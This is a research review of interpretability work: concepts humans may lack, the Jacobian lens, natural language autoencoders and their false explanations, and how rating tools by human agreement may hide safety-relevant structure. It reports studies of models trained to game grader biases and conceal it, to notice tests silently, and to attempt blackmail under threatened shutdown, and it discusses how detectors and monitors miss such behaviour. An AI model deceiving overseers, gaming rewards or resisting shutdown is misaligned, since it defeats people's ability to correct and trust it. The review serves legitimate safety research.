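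People can learn other concepts with effort. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that surprised Lee and the commentators. People have since learned from such moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

The only examples of distinctions that no human could grasp come from thought experiments. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask what lies halfway between love and hate, and answer with familiar states such as ambivalence and indifference. They then ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems of arithmetic cannot prove. People have no answer, but in a language model both ideas correspond to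 lists of numbers, and any two such lists have a midpoint. The midpoint's existence alone means nothing, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. But if a model reliably used the region around it for some purpose, the model might be drawing a distinction with no human counterpart.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin words for people and models to share. Their premise is that people and models divide the world into concepts differently, so a familiar word can mislead. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new word is also shorter than a paragraph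 of explanation, and people can combine it with other words.

One objection to coining new words is that people can explain any concept at length with existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but reply that someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time and could not form "houseboat". That is a good reason to coin words for convenience, but it doesn't show that a new word would help anyone understand something they couldn't before. Hewitt and colleagues themselves distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it.

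To teach a model a word, they add an entry to its vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data consists of prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They tried this with Google's Gemma in three demonstrations:

- Gemma never met requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words on the test questions. With a trained word in place of "ensure", it met them much more often.
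- When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten. A trained word for "diverse" made the guesses far more varied.
- They trained a word, "good_M", on the answers that Gemma itself rated highest and lowest. Requests for "extremely good_M" answers produced an average self-rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M".

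Only "good_M" conveys a concept from the model to people. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good_M", Gemma refused and mentioned unsafe ingredients. A person would probably expect a bad recipe. So the word revealed a difference, but in a concept that people already have.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), came closer to a concept people lack. It trained a new word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but can't recognize it by reading an answer. With the new word, a small Gemma model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

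They also trained words for seven simpler concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers. On average, these words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and tested its replies by putting them in the prompt in place of the word. Long descriptions condensed from its replies closed 83% of the gap, and the best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

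Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Human raters would presumably reject it as a description of a feature that shortens answers, although the word does shorten answers in at least two models, both made by Google.

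Later experiments have mostly used new words to control models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words outperformed a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes an "and" token trained to combine behaviours. Its closest neighbours in the ordinary vocabulary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1, whereas trained tokens for languages had similarities of 0.44 to 0.52 with the languages' names. A token can evidently work in a model without resembling any English word, but people understand this one well enough because they chose its function.

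In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) use a new word to mark examples of harmful behaviour during training, then remove it before release so that users cannot type it. After one model trained on reckless sports advice marked with an English phrase, 32% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included that phrase or a close variant. When a new word marked the examples instead, the same English prompts produced misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment. These experiments support using new words to control models, but they are weak evidence that people can use such words to learn what a model represents.

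### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn a model's concepts without words for them. The model, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

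For a given position, the search produces a best line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the best line and a worse one, and minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries of v at zero. (v = 0 satisfies the condition as written, so the actual calculation presumably requires some margin.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move.

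Many of the resulting directions fitted only one position or captured familiar ideas, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether it then chose the final version's moves more often on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they then tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

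The novelty filter is rough. It compares games rather than players' knowledge, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play.

Four grandmasters who had all won a world title took part. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no descriptions of the concepts and did not know which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

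| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 of 16.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn would chase it away, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour draws forward a pawn that protects Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on puzzles for this concept.

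Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. According to the 2023 version, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept but rejected the right move in a later one. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably did not learn the concept.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and this pattern of gains and losses implies at least 0.32 if each concept counts once. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

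Even a real improvement would not show that the players had learned these particular concepts. When Schut and colleagues taught concepts to a network, they compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters had no such comparison group, so they may have picked up AlphaZero's general style or started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they consider top players less susceptible to it, and describe the study as a proof of concept. The scores could also understate what the players learned, since the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

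There is other, fairly strong evidence that people can learn strategies from machines. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports that players learned machine-discovered strategies, applied them to new versions of a task, and passed them on to later players. It is less certain that people can learn a concept extracted from a model's activations. The AlphaZero study also can't show how many such concepts people are unable to learn, because it discarded nearly all the candidates before any person saw them.

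### The argument for concepts no one could grasp

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They argue that language models may contain such distinctions and that researchers could study them. Their argument has three premises: the possible distinctions among a model's internal states outnumber finite descriptions, current methods mostly look for distinctions that match human concepts, and researchers can locate and manipulate a structure before anyone can say what it means.

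In the counting premise, a distinction is any division of a model's possible states into two groups. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more such divisions than finite descriptions. Real networks have finitely many states, but the number of divisions is still enormous. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, which can be divided in 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways. Only about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters can be made from 26 letters and a space, so nearly all the divisions have no description of that length.

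The mathematics is correct but shows almost nothing about trained models. Ten coins on a table also have 1,024 arrangements and 10³⁰⁸ ways to divide those arrangements, but that doesn't mean the coins contain concepts beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most divisions are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses.

Another problem with the counting argument is that every feature researchers could ever isolate has a finite description. "States in which feature 1,383 exceeds 0.5" is one, and researchers can write down any direction they find in a network as a finite list of numbers. People may still lack a description they understand, but the counting argument doesn't address that.

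The claim about where methods search is stronger. Models could organise information in countless ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien life in such a large universe. One explanation is that researchers look for little besides familiar concepts. *Network Dissection* could find only concepts in its vocabulary, and a probe needs examples that people have already labelled.

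Sparse autoencoders depend less on human concepts, which come in only when people or judge models evaluate the features. *DECODE* classed many features as "noisy". Some of these could represent concepts unfamiliar to people, although many may really be noise.

AlphaZero provides some evidence that familiar concepts are not just a product of how researchers look for them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, even though the model had never seen a human game. A method that used no human labels also found several factors that people could interpret. Language models learn mostly from human text, so their concepts should overlap with human ones even more. This evidence shows that familiar concepts are present, but not what share of a model's concepts they make up.

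The best-supported premise is that researchers can work with a structure before they can interpret it. Schut and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero and used them to teach another network, but could describe the underlying concepts only loosely. Hoang and colleagues disrupted a language model's performance by removing nine features, without relying on descriptions of them. Pierucci and colleagues would count a structure as a candidate xeno-representation if researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it has reproducible effects, and attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable results.

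However, failed attempts at interpretation can't show that a structure is beyond human understanding. The Othello features could have seemed so until researchers tried "mine" and "yours". Understanding other such structures may take only a better idea, a new word or a few weeks of study. *Xeno-Interpretability* gives only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. Its argument justifies looking for unfamiliar structures, but gives no reason to expect any of them to remain unintelligible.

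### What raters do with an unfamiliar feature

When raters lack the concept a feature represents, they are likely to call the feature meaningless or give it the nearest familiar name.

Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. Some raters would see four unrelated things. Others would suggest "broken expectations", which is roughly right but may be too broad. Raters who saw only the strongest examples would accept that description, just as they would accept "animal" for a feature that detects dogs. Researchers could tell from a low correlation over all inputs that the description is inaccurate, but not that they lack the right concept.

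If people lack only a word for a concept, letting the tool describe it in a full sentence solves the problem. A tool limited to a short phrase will describe the joke-explaining feature poorly, but a sentence can describe it exactly, and raters can apply that sentence without any training.

If a concept takes study, the score depends on whether researchers ask people before or after they have studied it. Before the lesson, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, and ordinary players would presumably have done worse. They might well have answered "nothing" if asked then what the positions had in common. Even after the lesson, Schut and colleagues found it unclear exactly what united two puzzles for the same concept. People may therefore learn to use a concept but still be unable to agree on what its examples share, which leaves the feature behind it unrecognisable.

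*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that avoids this problem. A model teaches a person one of its concepts through discussion, examples and quizzes, and then the person predicts whether the concept applies to new cases. The model supplies the correct answers, as in the prediction task of Zimmermann and colleagues, but here people can study first. Someone who succeeds has learned something about the concept, even if they can't name it.

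A person's failure to learn the concept is harder to interpret, since the feature may be noise, the teaching may be poor, or the concept may be beyond that person. Teaching another network first, as Schut and colleagues did, can help. If a network learns to predict a feature on new examples and people don't, the feature follows a pattern, and people who rate it "meaningless" have not found that pattern yet.

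## Tools that must answer in words

Most of the tools described so far find a feature first and describe it afterwards. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly. The Jacobian lens turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder turns them into a few short paragraphs of English. Neither needs a rater to decide whether a description fits a feature. But something still determines which words the tools can use, and the text they produce can be readable but false.

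### A direction for every word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. A language model converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The lens estimates how a small change to an earlier layer's activations would change those scores, for the next token and for later ones.

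The effect of such a change varies with the text, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. Suppose that increasing the 17th number in the activations by one unit raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, but lowers it by 0.1 in a third. The 17th entry in the direction for "spider" is then the average, 0.1. In general,

J = average of ∂h′/∂h, and v = uJ

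where h is the list of activations in the chosen layer, h′ is the list in the final layer at the same or a later position, u holds the weights that turn h′ into one token's score, and v is that token's direction. Apart from some rescaling, the product v · h shows how strongly the current activations dispose the model to produce the token, now or later. The lens lists the tokens with the highest values. Averaging filters out effects that are peculiar to one prompt.

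The list often includes steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry was first "21", then "42" in a later layer, and finally "49".

In the middle layers, typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. The paper defines J-space as the set of activations that a few token directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added with positive weights. This resembles the sum that a sparse autoencoder computes, except that every direction has a name from the start. J-space makes up a small part of a model's activations, and never explained more than 10% of their variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

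The J-space part of a model's activations is small but has a large influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the activation pattern for each item into a part inside J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one item's J-space part for another's moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large change to the remainder did so in 5% of trials.

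The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on output. Their experiments on reasoning are better evidence. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

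### What a model can do without J-space

The researchers also suppressed J-space as a whole. At each position they removed the ten most active token directions across a band of layers, but spared the directions for any token the model was about to produce. At the strongest of three settings, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find an answer in a passage about as well as before.

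It also still wrote fluently, but more generically, because it no longer used what it would normally infer about the context. It did worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries and sonnets. School mathematics suffered much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results in its own text.

A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish and exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French".

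| Task | Usual answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently tracks the language in another way when it writes and when it notices the intruding sentence. The lens can miss such information. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Someone reading the lens while the model was writing could have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length.

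### Which concepts have a word

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. In the paper's example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about spiders or to a story about an eight-year-old who is afraid of them.

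The lens takes its vocabulary from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, whereas *Network Dissection* took its vocabulary from the people who assembled and annotated the dataset. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from strings that are common in a large collection of text, so a frequent English word is more likely to have its own direction than a rare word or one from a language with less text online. The lens is therefore biased towards concepts that many writers often name with short words. The paper describes ways to derive directions for longer phrases, but someone still has to propose the phrases.

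English words may affect the model's answers even in other languages. When the model was asked in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". The experiment doesn't show whether the boundaries of English concepts also influence answers in Chinese, but the lens would be a good way to test this.

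At some positions the researchers couldn't interpret the top tokens. They don't know whether these tokens reflect noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they failed to recognise. Raters have the same difficulty with a feature whose concept they lack.

### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder isn't limited to single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activations came from. It reads the explanation, without the activations or the original text, and tries to rebuild the activations. Training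 reduces

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the verbaliser's explanation of the activations h, and R(V(h)) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover them. This is the rebuilding error of a sparse autoencoder, with a piece of text in place of the list of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with small rebuilding errors more likely.

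Researchers report success as the share of variance explained, which compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the share is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. The tools for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalising drift from the resulting style during the main training. The writing still got steadily worse as training went on.

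The English therefore comes from Claude's summaries. The prompt asked Claude to list the four or five features of a text that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and suggested types such as genre, tone and unfinished grammar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. No human raters take part, but the tool starts from one model's guess about which features another would use, guided by researchers' list of categories.

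### Starting from false summaries

Researchers who retrained the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much these summaries matter. In one version, they gave every summary an extra sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, as one would expect, because a sentence that is always the same can't help distinguish one list of activations from another.

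In a harder test, they asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. The tool that started from these false summaries explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the tool that started from ordinary summaries. Yet a judge model found 99.3% of the first tool's claims implausible, meaning untrue of the text. The ordinary tool was only somewhat better, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% afterwards.

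One likely reason is that Claude's false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A tool that started only from what the ordinary summaries said about the end of the text reached 0.67, so most of the reconstruction may depend on that part. The test used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from this test that tools can reconstruct activations about equally well but differ in how plausible their explanations are.

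### False words that carry information

Researchers call the invented claims confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many are close to the truth. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. In the Opus 4.6 tool, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Claims that recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

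Lek and colleagues separately measured the usefulness and truth of explanations from four publicly released tools. To measure usefulness, they showed a judge model only the explanation and had it answer questions about features of the original text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To measure truth, they had another judge check each claim in the explanation against the text.

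| Model explained | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One of their examples suggests how a false claim can be informative. The text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation offers "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reconstructor could still use them, because they indicate that the text has just given someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the correct one.

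The loss rewards such clues whether or not the claims are true. When Lek and colleagues trained their own tools on three models, a combined measure of false claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude tools.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and reconstructing the activations. In a released tool for Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement made reconstruction detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be present. Still, paraphrasing had little effect on reconstruction, while masking the content words made it much worse, so reconstruction seems to depend on the gist more than on particular facts.

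In small artificial models, where the true content was known exactly, Dingeto found that the two copies developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on a false statement as a signal for something else. It is as if a verbaliser always wrote "mirror" when a story contained a key, and the reconstructor learned to treat "mirror" as "key". A separately trained reconstructor was mostly unaffected by the coded statements but still responded to the true ones.

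Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude tools by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but translating "there is a mirror" into French preserves the claim, so the test would miss a code made of false statements. Nobody has shown that tools for large models use such codes. Using an independent reconstructor would be a better check.

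The philosophical paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the general problem in terms of two things a sentence can do. Suppose an explanation says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part helps identify the state. The second part says what the state does, and reconstruction may not depend on it. If a false account of the state's purpose led to equally good reconstruction, the loss would not favor the true one.

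This objection is a sound criticism of the reconstruction score, but researchers can test explanations in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation that described Opus 4.6 as planning to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the rabbit to a mouse. They then took the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations and added it to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model's couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This result shows that the explanation identified something the model used, but not that every other claim in it was true.

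### More training and rewards for truth

Better reconstruction doesn't always make explanations more useful either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained tools for the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks similar to those in an audit. All the scores rose in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the tools got worse at revealing which mathematical method the model had used and in which period a book was written. They continued to improve at revealing a secret word that a model had been trained to hide. This is plausibly because the explanations have limited space, and training fills it with whatever reduces reconstruction error most.

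When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, false claims became rarer, but the text became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary tool invented events at Berkeley and Loyola. The tool rewarded for truth wrote of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but less informative, like describing a dog feature as "animal". Adding the reward for only the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness, though the tool became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

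Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction target instead. The usual loss scores a single best guess at the activations. If an explanation narrows them down to two opposite possibilities, the best single guess may be no better than before, so the verbaliser may get no credit for useful information. The new loss scores how well the text predicts the whole range of possible activations. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in false claims, but it still doesn't reward truth directly.

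### What auditors found

These tools make false claims, but they have also helped researchers find real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and then found some that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The explanations didn't have to be right in every detail, because the researchers could check the training data.

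They also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. A language model acting as an auditor had to find out why the model did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

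| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding a natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent could find the cause | No reliable benefit |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented study | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable benefit |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable benefit |

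The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder could name that idea, sometimes mentioning the Oxford study. But it did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits, and a version trained on a later layer did not mention the grading system.

The source of the answer is also unclear. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained the invented study. It may have read the connection from the activations, or the activations may have cued a link already stored in its weights. Either way, the answer can help an auditor find the fault, but it is a faithful report of what the altered model was representing at that moment only if the connection came from the activations.

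The Jacobian lens gave a similar result on a model with the same hidden aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 tokens even when the prompt was a multiplication problem, and neither appeared there for an ordinary model. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the two words among unremarkable entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

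In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. The single words were enough to locate something that affected the model's behaviour, but not to determine exactly what the model had recognised.

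Natural language autoencoders can also reveal that a model recognises a test without saying so, but someone has to decide which explanations count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 explanations from each transcript and flagged the transcript if a judge model found awareness of being tested in any of them. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The judge agreed with two authors on 97% of 186 explanations.

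That agreement depends on where the authors drew the boundary of the concept. In their examples, "GPQA-style question", which names a well-known AI benchmark, counts as awareness of an evaluation, but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. The distinction suits their purpose of finding out whether the model knew someone was testing an AI. Another reader might reasonably think that a model that believes it is sitting an exam also believes it is being tested.

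## Does scoring by human agreement hide what matters for safety?

People draw the boundary of "aware of being tested" in different places, but they all have some version of the concept. A model could also do something dangerous by means of internal structure that no rater would recognise. Researchers who choose tools by how well people understand the output might then end up with tools that leave this structure out. This worry rests on four premises:

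1. Models use structure that fits no concept people share.
2. Tools selected for human agreement return less of that structure than other tools would.
3. Some dangerous behaviour depends on that structure.
4. Other checks would not catch the behaviour.

All four premises have to hold, so finding one convincing is not enough. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only about 24% (0.7⁴). The 70% figure is invented, and a 24% chance of missing a serious danger would still justify precautions.

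### Structure that raters don't recognise

The argument requires only structure that raters fail to recognise when they see it, not the xeno-representations of Pierucci and colleagues, which no human concept captures. There is reasonable evidence for such structure. Grandmasters missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves before they studied its solutions, and Hoang and colleagues badly damaged a language model's performance by removing nine features they had chosen without using descriptions.

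A single familiar word, such as "lie", can also cover cases that a model represents differently. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained detectors to tell lies from honest answers using a model's activations. They measured how often a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. In Mistral Small 3.1, a detector trained on simple lies such as fabrications scored 0.84 when the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, for example that it was human. The same detector scored 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, so it usually ranked the honest answer as more deceptive.

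Moustafa and colleagues think that the model represents these two kinds of lie in opposite ways. The detector may instead have learned something like confidence, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between the training and test data probably contributed to the result. Either way, people call both cases lies, but the detector found no single pattern in the activations that covers both.

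### What selection removes

With a standard sparse autoencoder, human agreement matters only after training, when researchers use ratings to choose between designs or decide which features to show. If 1,000 of 10,000 features are unfamiliar, and raters approve 80% of the familiar features and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, the approved set contains 7,200 familiar features and 100 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar share falls from 10% to about 1.4%.

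Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use a filter of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. A language model auditor then tries to identify the behaviour using various tools. The sparse autoencoder tool lists the 50 most active features at each token, and a judge model scores whether they share a theme. The tool discards low-scoring positions because, the researchers write, these probably reflect noise. That is likely true of most such positions, and the auditor could not have read the unfiltered output. But the filter would also discard a position where the audited model combined features that no person would group together.

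Missing descriptions can have a similar effect. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. On 12 of these models, they looked at up to 150 features whose activation had risen most during this training. A judge model read the features' descriptions and decided which were relevant to the quirk. The score was

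relevant features ÷ features with a description

so a feature without a description counted neither for nor against the tool. If 30 of the 150 features have no description and 6 of the others are relevant, the score is 6 ÷ 120 = 0.05. It would be 0.05 whether the 30 had nothing to do with the quirk or were its main cause.

This rule has an innocent explanation, since a judge model can't assess a missing description, and a feature may lack one only because nobody has generated it. The autoencoder did badly, with only one of the 12 models scoring above the level expected from noise (0.062 against a threshold of 0.057), and Szablewski and colleagues left the method out of their main results. Missing descriptions may explain some of that failure, but the prompts probably mattered more. The prompts were unrelated to the quirks, and when the researchers used prompts on military subjects, all five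 submarine models passed the threshold.

If autoencoders themselves discard structure that lies depend on, lie detectors should do worse with autoencoder features than with raw activations. Moustafa and colleagues made this comparison on Gemma 2 27B.

| Kind of lie | Detector trained on other lies: raw activations | Same, with features | Detector trained on this kind of lie: raw activations | Same, with features |
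|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a question on a dangerous subject | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The detectors trained on other lies mostly scored near or below 0.5, so they had little useful signal to lose. The detectors trained on the same kind of lie are more informative. They used activations from after the researchers had asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive. Their scores with features and with raw activations differed by at most 0.03, which is evidence against a large loss inside the autoencoder. But these detectors could use all 131,072 features, whatever their descriptions, so the result does not show how much signal a later filter for human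 agreement would remove.

### Lies that deception features missed

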